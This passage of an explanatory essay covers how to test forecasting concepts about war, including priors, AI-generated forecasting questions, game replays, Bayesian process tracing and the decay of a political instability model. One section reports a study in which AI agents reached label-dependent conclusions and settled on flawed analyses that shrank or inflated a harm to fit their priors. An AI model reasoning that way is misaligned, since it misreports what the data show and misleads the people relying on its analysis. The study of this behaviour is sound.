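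A *robust prior* allows for this possibility from the start. For instance, the tester might give 80% of the weight to the forecast from the other domains and 20% to a vague prior that treats a wide range of effects as plausible. Bayes' rule shifts the weight toward whichever prior predicted the crises better. In this example, the weight on the forecast from the other domains falls from 80% to 26%, and the estimate moves from −0.1 to −0.7. If the crises had given a log odds ratio of 1 instead, that weight would have risen to 93%.

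A robust prior protects the tester less when there are few crises. Suppose only one of 13 flagged crises escalates, compared with 10 of 39 others. Luck could easily explain this poor showing for the concept, so the weight on the other domains falls only from 80% to 57%. With so few crises, the result depends mainly on how similar the tester assumed the domains to be.

### Choosing the domains in advance

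An enthusiast can bias the forecast by trying many domains and keeping only those in which the concept worked. Suppose the concept has no effect on average but helps in some domains and misleads in others, with τ again at 0.5. The enthusiast measures it in 12 domains and reports the best six. Typically, those six will have an average log odds ratio of about 0.44 and will vary much less than the full set, with an apparent τ of only about 0.13. The model will then forecast an effect in war of between 0.1 and 0.8. Dropping the failures makes the concept look effective and consistent, and the false consistency makes the forecast for war look more precise than it is.

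The enthusiast can do the same thing with translations. If hollow backing fails to predict lockouts when it means an empty strike fund, the enthusiast can try another definition that might predict them, such as other unions cancelling a march. The tester should therefore register the list of domains, the definitions of the flag and of escalation in each, and the model before looking at any outcomes, then report the results for every domain on the list.

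### Whether small disputes are a guide to great wars

Minor military disputes are the most tempting source of extra cases because there are thousands of them and they involve the same governments, armies and alliances as great wars. In both, an attacker has to guess whether the other side's allies will fight, and a researcher who studied only great wars would miss most of these guesses. Many wars also begin as small disputes, and nobody knows at the time which ones will grow.

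But governments may behave differently when the stakes are higher. An attacker might test a weak alliance by seizing a border post but not risk nuclear war on the same evidence. Allies who see a great war coming may start planning together again, which would remove the pattern in the cases that matter most. A predictor can also work at one step towards war but not another, as in the near-crisis data for the Middle East.

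The tester can partly settle this by checking whether the effect changes with the stakes. The tester has to measure the stakes by something known when the dispute starts, such as the combined size of the armies. Sorting disputes by how many people died would select cases by their outcome and bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose the log odds ratio is 1.4 in disputes between states with 10,000 soldiers in total, 1.1 with 100,000 and 0.8 with a million. If the trend continued, it would be 0.5 with ten million. A hierarchical model that ignored army size would forecast 1.1, the average of the three groups, which is more than twice as high. The trend might also stop or reverse beyond the range of the data. Small disputes are therefore good evidence of whether hollow backing influences governments at all, but much weaker evidence of how large its effect is in the biggest wars.

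### Questions that AI systems write and resolve

Another way to get more cases is to ask about smaller events that resolve quickly. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and proposed questions about the coming months. Other agents kept only the questions they rated non-trivial, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. From 14,073 drafts in autumn 2025, the system kept 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of that year, and AI agents also resolved them.

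This is enough to detect effects that would take decades to find in crises. In the earlier example, showing that a concept improved Brier scores by 0.02 took about 350 questions. The system produced four times as many questions in less than a week, and all of them resolved within three months. Roughly 350 covered international security, diplomacy over the war in Gaza or Iran's nuclear programme.

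The questions were mostly sound. A human forecaster checked a random sample of 100 and found three that should have been cancelled, for example because the necessary data never appeared. The AI agents had resolved four of the 100 wrongly, including two of those three. Other experts were harsher, accepting 112 of 149 questions and rejecting 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

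Even a small error rate can ruin a test of a rare event. One of the 100 checked questions had resolved "yes" when the right answer was "no". If the same error affected 1% of 1,000 questions, and only 10 of the events had really happened, about half of the recorded events would be false. The danger is greater for obscure events than for wars, because it is easy to check whether somebody has started a war. Bosse and colleagues found that agents struggled to establish that something had *not* happened when few people would have reported it. One such question asked whether the United States would add at least five people or organizations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. A question about whether two allies had quietly cancelled a planning meeting would be at least as hard.

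The questions also overlap, because differently worded questions can depend on the same event, such as a ceasefire. The system checked for duplicates, and a language model rated 70% of sampled pairs within the same topic as completely different, but even those pairs can have correlated outcomes. If the outcomes of the 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy had a pairwise correlation of just 0.1, they would carry about as much information as nine independent questions.

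Small improvements are hard to prove even with this many questions. When Bosse and colleagues had a model break 500 of the questions into smaller ones before forecasting, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They call this significant, but the new method did better in only 94.4% of resampled datasets, just short of the usual 95% threshold. The research on the smaller questions also took place two days after the original research, so newer information may explain some of the gain.

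Generated questions are best used to test what a concept implies about common events. If allies with hollow backing have stopped planning together, they should also cancel more exercises and deliver promised weapons late. The tester can ask hundreds of questions about exercises and deliveries, and compare forecasters who know the concept with forecasters who don't. If those who know it do better, the concept would be more believable, but this would not establish that hollow backing leads to war, because enemies might not notice the late deliveries.

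### Replaying a strategy game

A crisis happens only once, so nobody can find out how often it would have escalated, but a researcher can replay a computer game from a saved position. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study AI forecasters. These forecasters now match top human performance on ordinary questions, and the institute wants to know how well they do on two harder kinds.

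A *conditional* question is about how likely one event is if another happens, while a *causal* question is about what difference the other event makes to that likelihood. Suppose allies tend to stop planning together because they already expect a war that they cannot win. Hollow backing would then be a good warning of war, but persuading the allies to resume planning wouldn't prevent one. It is very hard to tell from historical records whether hollow backing causes war or only predicts it. In *Freeciv*, a researcher can load the same crisis repeatedly, change only whether the allies prepare together, and count how often war follows.

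Alexander gives no results from the game. About a year earlier, a test by the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. He argues that the game can provide preliminary evidence because the gap in performance between ordinary, conditional and causal questions might be similar in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. This is plausible for comparing forecasters, which is what the institute is doing.

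*Freeciv* is less convincing for testing a concept about war. Hollow backing matters in the game only if the programmers or the players make it matter. A computer-controlled player that never checks its rivals' military plans cannot exploit a hollow alliance, however often the researcher replays the game. In the hierarchical model, the game is another domain, which probably differs from war more than border disputes do.

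Replays also have to cover many crises. Suppose a researcher saves 20 crises and plays each one 200 times with joint planning and 200 times without, for 8,000 games in all. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across crises, and about a fifth of games end in war, the standard error of the average effect is about 3.5 points. Playing ten times as many games from the same 20 crises would reduce it only to 3.4. Spreading the original 8,000 games over 100 crises would reduce it to 1.7.

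### How framing changes an AI's conclusions

A tester with historical cases, expert opinions and simulations might ask an AI to combine them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this consistently. Four agents received 843 invented records: 31 historical analogues, 76 expert assessments and 736 runs of a military simulation. They had to estimate the probability that an attacker would achieve decisive success against an island in 2028. The numbers were the same each time, but the labels described China attacking Taiwan, Turkey attacking Cyprus, or an unnamed "State A" attacking "State B".

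The true probability was 0.58 in every version, but the agents gave higher estimates for Turkey and Cyprus than for China and Taiwan. This matched their prior beliefs, which Yang had measured separately by asking them to compare the scenarios before they saw any data. The yes-or-no answers of one agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly depended on the labels.

An agent may be right to use prior knowledge, because Taiwan and Cyprus are different. But the tester wants to know what *these data* imply. If the agent mixes in its own prior without saying so, and the tester then multiplies the result by prior odds, the prior is counted twice.

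Yang reports the agents' conclusions but not how much weight they gave to each kind of record, so it's unclear whether the labels made them favour the simulations, the experts or the history. The weighting matters a lot because simulation runs made up 87% of the records, so an agent that treated every record equally would have based its answer almost entirely on the simulation.

A medical version of the experiment, using data on whether an exposure caused throat cancer, gave clearer evidence of how agents reach a favoured conclusion. When the right analysis showed harm, all four agents ran more commands after finding that result if the exposure was labelled "COVID-19 vaccination" than if it was labelled "alcohol". With the vaccination label, three of the four were also more likely to finish with a flawed analysis that made the harm look smaller. When Yang changed the data so that the right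 analysis showed no harm and the flawed one showed harm, those three agents became more likely to finish with the flawed analysis when the label was "alcohol".

Clearer instructions only partly solved the problem. One agent, GLM-5.2, concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of runs about alcohol and 12% of runs about vaccination. After Yang specified which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the figure for vaccination rose to 46%.

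A tester can avoid much of this by fixing the weights for each kind of evidence in advance and giving the agent data with neutral labels. The tester can then repeat the analysis with the real names. If the answer changes, the difference comes from the agent's prior beliefs or choice of method, not from the data.

### Clues from inside a single case

If analysts flagged a crisis that then escalated, it counts as one success for the concept, but it may also have left letters, minutes and memoirs. In *process tracing*, a researcher uses such clues to work out which of several explanations accounts for a single event. In the Bayesian version, the researcher estimates how probable each clue would be under each explanation.

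Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, worked through a tax reform in Chile. In 2005, the right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax benefit for wealthy shareholders that it had long defended. Fairfield's explanation was that President Ricardo Lagos had forced its hand. During an election campaign dominated by inequality, he publicly challenged the opposition to abolish the benefit, and it feared losing votes if it refused. The rival explanations were that:

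- Chile's stable institutions encouraged the parties to cooperate
- the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer cared much about the benefit
- the opposition was simply following the average voter's financial interests, as it usually did

One clue was that centre-left governments had considered abolishing the benefit several times since 1990, but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman put the probability of finding this clue at 20% if the president's challenge was decisive. If stable institutions were the reason, they put it at 0.02%, because those institutions should have produced agreement on the earlier occasions as well. The likelihood ratio is 20 / 0.02, or 1,000.

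They convert likelihood ratios to *decibels*, the unit used for the loudness of sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. This lets the researcher combine clues by adding their decibels instead of multiplying their ratios. A Bayes factor of 20, like the one in the earlier crisis example, is 13 decibels.

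The same clue provided only 3 decibels of evidence against the explanation that wealthy supporters had stopped caring. Those supporters might still have cared in the 1990s but not in 2005, so Fairfield and Charman gave the clue a probability of 10% under that explanation. The strength of a clue therefore depends on which rival explanation the researcher compares it with. A researcher who considered only the favoured explanation could not tell whether the clue was strong or weak.

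The full analysis used six clues:

| Clue | Against stable institutions | Against wealthy supporters losing interest | Against following the average voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked earlier attempts | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Government sources credited the challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks with business had failed after 2001 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| An adviser on the right said legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
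| A right-leaning newspaper reported that campaign advisers feared a "trap" | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A legislator on the right admitted accepting the reform reluctantly | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total, in decibels | 156 | 133 | 115 |

Even the smallest total, 115 decibels, is a ratio of about 300 billion to one.

### From one case to the concept

Strong evidence about why one war began is much weaker evidence for a general concept. Suppose a flagged crisis escalates, and historians later find a memo in which the attacker's generals note that the other side's allies have stopped planning together. The chance of finding such a memo might be 10% if hollow backing prompted the attack and 0.5% if something else did. That ratio of 20 to 1 gives 13 decibels of evidence that hollow backing prompted *this* attack.

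But the concept is a claim about crises in general. Suppose hollow backing prompts 40% of the wars in flagged crises if the concept is real. If it is not, an attacker may still exploit a hollow alliance now and then, so the figure might be 5%. The chance of finding the memo is then

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 4.3%

if the concept is real, and

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 1%

if it is not. The memo multiplies the odds that the concept is real by about 4.4, not 20. Even absolute proof that hollow backing prompted this war would multiply them by only 40 / 5 = 8.

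That is still a lot for one case. In the earlier example with 60% and 20%, a flagged crisis that escalates multiplies the odds by 3. Finding the memo as well raises that to about 13. But the tester has to search every flagged war equally hard and count the searches that find nothing, each of which multiplies the odds by 0.97 by the same figures. The tester also has to search flagged crises that stayed quiet just as hard, since the would-be attacker may have noticed the hollow alliance and held back anyway.

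### The dispute over the numbers

Critics object that nobody can know whether the probability of a clue is 0.02% or 0.2%. In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) argued that advocates of Bayesian process tracing give researchers too little guidance on how to carry it out and understate what can go wrong. Fairfield and Charman themselves call their figure of 20% for the first clue somewhat arbitrary. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017), the article that the Chilean example accompanies, they accept that researchers cannot specify such probabilities unambiguously.

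Fairfield and Charman's own consistency check shows how serious this is. The order in which a researcher considers the clues shouldn't affect the final result, but when they went through the six clues in a different order, some of the combined probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. They then adjusted the numbers in both versions until the results agreed. This removed contradictions from their reasoning, but the agreement isn't independent evidence that the numbers are right.

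Clues may also share a source. A finance official and former president Lagos both told Fairfield that the challenge had forced the opposition to give way. The two had probably discussed it, so Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one clue worth 10 decibels rather than as two separate clues, which could have doubled the weight.

They treated the three clues from the right as close to independent, which is harder to defend. Together, these clues provide 90 decibels of evidence against the explanation based on stable institutions. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that people on the right all believed the same wrong story, and that this story would have led them to make the same three statements as readily as the truth would. The three clues together could then provide no more than about 30 decibels. The total against stable institutions would fall from 156 decibels to 96, which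 still strongly favors the explanation based on the president's challenge. In a case with weaker clues, a correction of this size could reverse the conclusion.

Fairfield and Charman tested how much their conclusion depended on the exact numbers. When they divided most of the likelihood ratios by 50, the leading explanation's advantage over its closest rival fell from 115 decibels to about 40, or roughly 11,000 to one. The ranking of the explanations is therefore much more trustworthy than the size of the advantage.

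Another criticism is that the calculation assumes exactly one explanation on the list is true, but real events often have several causes. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that explanations can share a cause and still exclude each other. For example, "hollow backing alone", "domestic unrest alone" and "both together" are three separate explanations of a war, and only one can be true. This solves the logical problem, but five possible causes can combine in 31 ways, and the researcher would have to judge the probability of every clue under each combination.

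The strongest argument for using numbers is that they let readers see disagreements that would be hidden if scholars used the same words. In *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (2025), Fairfield and Charman point out that two scholars might both say that a clue "moderately" favours an explanation when one means 8 decibels and the other 18. They suggest giving a range when a single figure is too hard to justify, and add that some errors will cancel out over several clues.

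That last point is true only of random errors. If a researcher's judgments of six clues are each off by about 5 decibels in random directions, the total will typically be off by about 12. But if the researcher favours one explanation and overrates every clue's support for it by 5 decibels, the total will be off by 30.

The method can also show that evidence is weak. Fairfield and Charman re-examined a study of why large oil companies had supported moderate climate policies. The study had concluded that the companies expected an advantage over their competitors, and were probably not trying to prevent stricter rules. Three of the four main clues favoured the first explanation, by 4, 3 and 7 decibels, and the fourth favoured the second by 12. Together they favoured the first by 2 decibels, which means the evidence was only about 1.6 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second.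 Other researchers might choose different numbers, but those numbers would have to differ considerably to make the evidence strong.

A tester who uses clues from inside a crisis should have several people judge them separately, without knowing which explanation the concept's author prefers. The tester can also measure whether these judges exaggerate by giving them clues from old cases where later discoveries showed which explanation was right. Suppose the judges considered two explanations equally likely at the start, and the clues they rated at 30 decibels favoured the wrong one in one case out of 20. Those clues were worth only about 13 decibels, so the tester should mark down the judges' other ratings too.

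## Decide what the result permits, and keep testing

A concept can pass its test and then stop working. This seems to have happened to a CIA-funded model of political instability. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) reported that the model had predicted 86% of the outbreaks in a test on later years. Other researchers have since found that its predictions got worse.

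### A model that passed

The model forecasts two years ahead whether a stable country will become unstable through civil war, genocide, state collapse or a sharp turn away from democracy. Goldstone and colleagues found 141 such episodes between 1955 and 2003 and had usable data on 117. They matched each one with three randomly chosen countries from the same region and year that stayed stable. After trying many variables, they kept four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority.

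Regime type mattered most. The riskiest type was *partial democracy with factionalism*, in which leaders compete in elections but polarized blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Goldstone and colleagues cite Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples of factionalism. Other things being equal, the odds of instability in this type of regime were 37 times those in a full autocracy, with a 95% interval from 13.5 to 101.

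For the test, they ranked every eligible country by risk in each year from 1995 to 2004, estimating the weight of each variable only from earlier years. If we treat the top fifth of each ranking as flagged, the results were:

| | Became unstable | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets. Only 7% of the cases it flagged became unstable, but this was still far higher than the 0.3% of unflagged cases that did, so the flags were informative.

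The test was less independent than it looks, because 17 of the 21 onsets were in the data that Goldstone and colleagues had used to choose the variables. The model put three of the four new onsets in the top fifth. Random rankings would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the model passes this smaller test too. But with only four onsets, the 95% interval for the share it catches runs from 19% to 99%.

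The political scientist James Vreeland raised another possible leak. Coders take low-level violence into account when they rate factionalism, so the model might partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. This answers Vreeland's objection, but coders who know that a country later collapsed might still be quicker to call its earlier politics factional.

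The risk from factionalism looks smaller when measured by year than by period. Marshall and Cole report in *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* that nearly two-thirds of recorded periods of factionalism led to instability. That is compatible with a test in which 93% of flags were false alarms, because each flag covers one year and a period of factionalism can last for many. At 7% a year, the chance of an onset within 15 years is about two-thirds.

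### Why the model got worse

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time. It peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years.

Luck could explain part of this. If the model's true success rate were 70%, it would predict at least 18 of 21 onsets about 9% of the time. If its accuracy varied only by chance over five decades, the test decade would have a one-in-five chance of being the best. Overfitting may also have contributed, but it cannot easily explain why accuracy peaked in the test decade, because the researchers had chosen the variables using the earlier decades too.

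The world may also have changed. The Arab Uprisings, which began in late 2010, brought instability to autocracies, to which the model assigns fairly low risk. Bowlsby and colleagues found that these uprisings alone did not account for the decline. They also found similar problems in two other models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, so bad luck with a single model is a less convincing explanation. The success rate of nonviolent mass movements has also fallen, from more than 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010, according to a finding cited in *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl et al., 2026).

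The third possibility is that governments acted on the forecasts and prevented some of the predicted crises. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts *self-negating* and note that a forecast's own influence can look like a change in the world. But prevention would have to be very effective to explain a large decline in the share of onsets caught. Suppose it had stopped a third of the onsets in flagged countries during the test. The model would then have caught 12 of 15 onsets, or 80%, instead of 18 of 21, or 86%. To bring the figure down to 60%, prevention would have had to stop three-quarters of the onsets in flagged countries. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), forecasts can more realistically help the United Nations and governments limit the consequences of a conflict than prevent it.

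The most likely explanation therefore seems to be that the world changed, and that luck played some part. The next few years of data could help to distinguish this from prevention. Both could reduce onsets in flagged countries, but only a changed world could also add onsets in unflagged ones.

Self-negation could still be a serious problem if governments act on a concept's forecasts. Suppose a crisis with hollow backing has a 50% chance of escalating, but allies who hear a public forecast of 30% or more will resume planning and cut the chance to 10%. Then no public forecast can be right, because any forecast of 30% or more lowers the risk to 10% and any lower forecast leaves it at 50%. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar argument about economic forecasts in 1928, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

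That paper proves that forecasters can always make their probabilities match the outcomes over a long series, even when the forecasts influence events. But such forecasts may explain none of the differences between cases. In the example, half of the crises have a 50% chance of escalating and half have a 10% chance, so about 30% escalate overall. A forecaster who alternated between 29% and 31% would look accurate on average, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the forecasts about which crises are dangerous.

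### Watching for decay

After a concept passes, the tester has to keep registering flags and scoring outcomes to notice if it stops working. An e-value suits this well because the tester can check it after every case. The tester bets against the concept's original claim, using a weaker version as the alternative, and a large e-value is a warning that the concept has weakened.

With so few events, it takes years to detect that a model has got worse. Suppose the instability model once identified 86% of onsets in advance and now identifies 60%. At the test decade's rate of about two onsets a year, detecting the fall with 80% power would take 19 onsets, or nine years. That calculation treats the 86% as exactly known, but it was estimated from only 21 onsets. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the number of new onsets needed to about 46, which would take 22 years.

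Hollow backing is no easier to monitor. If the chance of escalation in flagged crises fell from 50% to 25%, the tester would need 23 flagged crises, or about 18 years, to detect the change. More common events that the concept implies, such as cancelled exercises and late weapons deliveries, may give an earlier warning. If allies who make hollow promises stop cancelling exercises, the pattern behind the concept has probably changed.

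The tester should also record what each government did in response to a flag, and when. Otherwise a crisis that calmed down because of the warning will count against the concept. If the response is cheap, a government can respond to a random half of the flags and test the concept on the half that got no response. But this doubles the wait for those 23 crises to about 37 years, and the government gives up half of the benefit of responding in the meantime.

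### How long a verdict takes

Waiting times depend mainly on how common the outcome is. The table uses the numbers of events from the earlier power calculations, and assumes independent cases and rates that stay the same:

| What the tester wants to do | Events needed | Wars between states | Onsets of instability | International crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept that ranks cases well (AUC of 0.75) | 10 | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
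| Detect a weaker one (AUC of 0.65) | 26 | 52 years | 12 years | 5 years |
| Check whether its probabilities are accurate | 100 | 200 years | 48 years | 20 years |

The last column is for concepts that predict crises. A concept that predicts which crises escalate has to be tested on escalations. If a fifth of crises escalate, there is only about one escalation a year, so collecting a hundred would take about a century. The war column may also be too optimistic if the long peace reflects a real fall in the rate of war.

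A more serious problem with a two-century test is that the concept may not predict equally well for that long. The instability model's performance declined within about 15 years of its best period. A result based on 200 years of wars would be an average over several periods with different conditions, and could be wrong about the current one.

### Refuted, unsupported or untestable

A concept that has not passed a test may still be a good one, so the tester should say which of three situations applies.

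A claim is *refuted* if the data rule it out. Suppose only three of 20 flagged crises escalate. If the true chance were 50%, as claimed for hollow backing, three or fewer would escalate in only about one in 800 such tests, so the data refute that claim. They don't show that the concept is useless, because the 95% interval for the true chance runs from 3% to 38%. Flagged crises might still have a 30% chance of escalating, compared with a base rate of 20%.

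A claim is *unsupported* if the data are consistent with the concept being either useful or worthless. Small tests usually produce this result.

A claim is *untestable* if no practical test could show whether it is right. Sometimes the claim is too vague for any outcome to contradict it, and the remedy is to rewrite it. In other cases the claim is precise but the events are too rare. A concept about confrontations between three nuclear powers might apply once in 50 years, so nobody should say that it has passed or failed a test.

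### How to report an inconclusive test

Suppose the tester has scored hollow backing on 20 new crises. The analysts flagged five, of which two escalated. Two of the other 15 also escalated. A useful report might read:

> Two of the five flagged crises escalated (40%), compared with two of the other 15 (13%). We estimate that the flag multiplies the odds of escalation by 3.9, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 32 (one-sided p = 0.25). If the concept were as strong as claimed, it would have had a 35% chance of passing this test. Before the new crises began, the AI compared at least 40 concepts with older crises and submitted only this one. The Bayes factor is 1.8, which raises a prior probability of 5% to 8%. The concept remains unsupported, and we plan to test it again when we have 52 crises, in about six years.

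Without the interval, readers might take p = 0.25 to mean that the flag makes no difference, although the data are also compatible with a very strong effect. From the power, they can see that even a concept as good as claimed would probably have failed the test. The number of concepts tried lets them allow for the possibility that this one did well by chance. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the claim is true, instead of 5%, would now put it at 64%.

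The report is worth publishing even though its result is inconclusive. If three independent tests each give a Bayes factor of 1.8, together they give almost 6. That evidence is lost if researchers don't publish inconclusive tests, and if they publish only the successes, the combined result will be much too favourable.

### How sure to be before acting

Governments often have to decide before the verdict arrives. Let q be the probability that the concept is real, B the gain from acting on it if it is, and C the loss from acting on it if it is not, both compared with not acting. The average result of acting is

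qB − (1 − q)C

This is positive when qB is greater than (1 − q)C. Moving the terms with q to one side gives q(B + C) > C, so the government should act if

q > C / (B + C)

Suppose a foreign ministry considers assigning extra analysts to every flagged crisis. If the concept is worthless, this wastes $100,000 per crisis. If the concept is real, the earlier and better advice is worth an average of $4.9 million per crisis after paying for the analysts. The threshold is therefore 0.1 / (4.9 + 0.1) = 2%. The inconclusive test left an 8% probability that the concept is real, which is above the threshold, so assigning the analysts gains about $300,000 per flagged crisis on average. If later results are bad, the ministry can move the analysts elsewhere.

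Now suppose the government is considering building permanent bases in countries whose allies' support looks hollow. The bases are worth $3 billion if the concept is real, but the government loses $9 billion if it isn't, partly because the bases provoke the neighbours, and it cannot easily withdraw. The threshold for building them is therefore 9 / (3 + 9) = 75%. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, six flagged crises raised the probability that a concept was real from 9% to 67%. At 67%, building the bases would still lose about $1 billion on average.

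Even a real concept raises false alarms, so B has to be an average over all flagged crises, including those that don't escalate. The same formula works for a decision about a single case, with the probability of the event in place of q. In the test of the instability model, 18 flags were correct and 233 were false. Responding to every flag would have been worthwhile only if the gain from responding to a correct flag was at least 13 times the loss from responding to a false one.

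Researchers often set thresholds without considering the harm that errors would cause. Goldstone and colleagues chose a cut-off that misclassified about the same percentage of unstable and stable cases in their matched data. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) illustrates an early-warning tool with a trigger at 97.5%, but describes that figure as arbitrary and says users can adjust it to the level of risk they accept. Either rule may be convenient for comparing models, but a government that adopts one implicitly judges how bad false alarms are.

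*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models when an analyst should warn a leader, using the leader's valuation of true, false and missed alerts rather than the analyst's. An alert that comes too late for a response counts as missed. The model must also penalize every alert, because otherwise the analyst would do best to issue one immediately. Low-stakes uses of a concept need a similar penalty, because a ministry that assigns extra analysts to every crisis is no longer prioritizing any of them.

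### When to wait for more cases

Even when the probability is above the threshold, it may be better to wait. Suppose the government thinks there is an 80% chance that hollow backing is real. Building the bases now would gain 0.8 × $3 billion − 0.2 × $9 billion = $0.6 billion on average.

Alternatively, it could first run the test on 52 crises, which a real concept passes 82% of the time and a worthless one at most 5% of the time. If it builds only after a pass, the average gain is

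0.8 × 0.82 × $3 billion − 0.2 × 0.05 × $9 billion ≈ $1.9 billion

This is about three times as much, because the test prevents nearly all of the expensive mistakes. But the test takes just over ten years, so waiting is worthwhile unless the delay reduces the value of the bases by more than about a tenth each year. If war seems likely within five years, the government may have to decide on the evidence it has.

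The ministry has no reason to wait before adding the extra analysts. By waiting, it would give up an average of $300,000 per flagged crisis and gain nothing over starting now and stopping if the concept fails. Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision and the decision would be hard to reverse.

### Do higher stakes require more evidence?

The formula does not generally require a government to have stronger evidence before acting on a concept just because the decision concerns war and peace. If the gain and the loss both become ten times as large, C / (B + C) stays the same. The threshold rises only if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain.

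Drastic actions still call for caution. They are often irreversible, so testing first is more valuable, and they leave less room for error in q. If an enthusiast puts q at 80% and it is really 60%, the decision about the bases goes from right to badly wrong, while the decision about the analysts stays the same. And an enemy who learns that a government sends troops whenever it sees hollow backing could fake the signs to provoke a deployment.

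*Scored on the CIA's Instability Model* (Armitage, 2026) cites the instability model's accuracy of more than 80%, places the United States in the highest-risk category, and argues that the case for leaving the union is getting stronger. Crosscheck's *Did the CIA's Instability Model Put the US in the Highest-Risk Category* (2026) rated the claim about the category "mixed", because the country had met the criteria in 2020 but academics, not the CIA, had done the scoring. The accuracy figure is weak support for secession. Most of the model's flags were false alarms even in its best decade, its predictions later got worse, and a secession would be very hard to undo.

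The opposing argument is that ignoring a true warning also does harm. A government that refuses to act until it is 95% sure is behaving as if acting on a false warning were 19 times as bad as ignoring a true one. That standard may be reasonable for starting a war, but it is far too strict for sending a mediator.

The economists Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*. They simulated policies that respond to uncertain forecasts, and estimated that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in countries with recent violence. If a programme guided by a concept returned $26 per dollar when the concept was real and nothing when it was not, the spending would be worthwhile on average if the concept had more than a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of being real. According to a World Bank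 blog post, governments need the courage to spend on highly uncertain cases because prevention has to begin while countries are still at peace.

These returns come from simulations, so they depend on assumptions about how well prevention works. They also cannot justify every response to a warning, since sending troops to the wrong border might start a war. Mueller and colleagues emphasize sound economic policy and international support for it, which do little harm if no war was coming.

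High stakes justify more research. In the example of the bases, testing first was worth an extra $1.3 billion before counting the cost of delay. If the gain and the loss were ten times as large, testing first would be worth an extra $13 billion, while the researchers' salaries would stay the same. But the cost of each year's delay would also be ten times as large. So when the stakes are high, a government should pay for more archival work, more analysts to judge each case and more evidence from other domains, instead of waiting longer for new crises. It can take the cheap, reversible precautions in the meantime.
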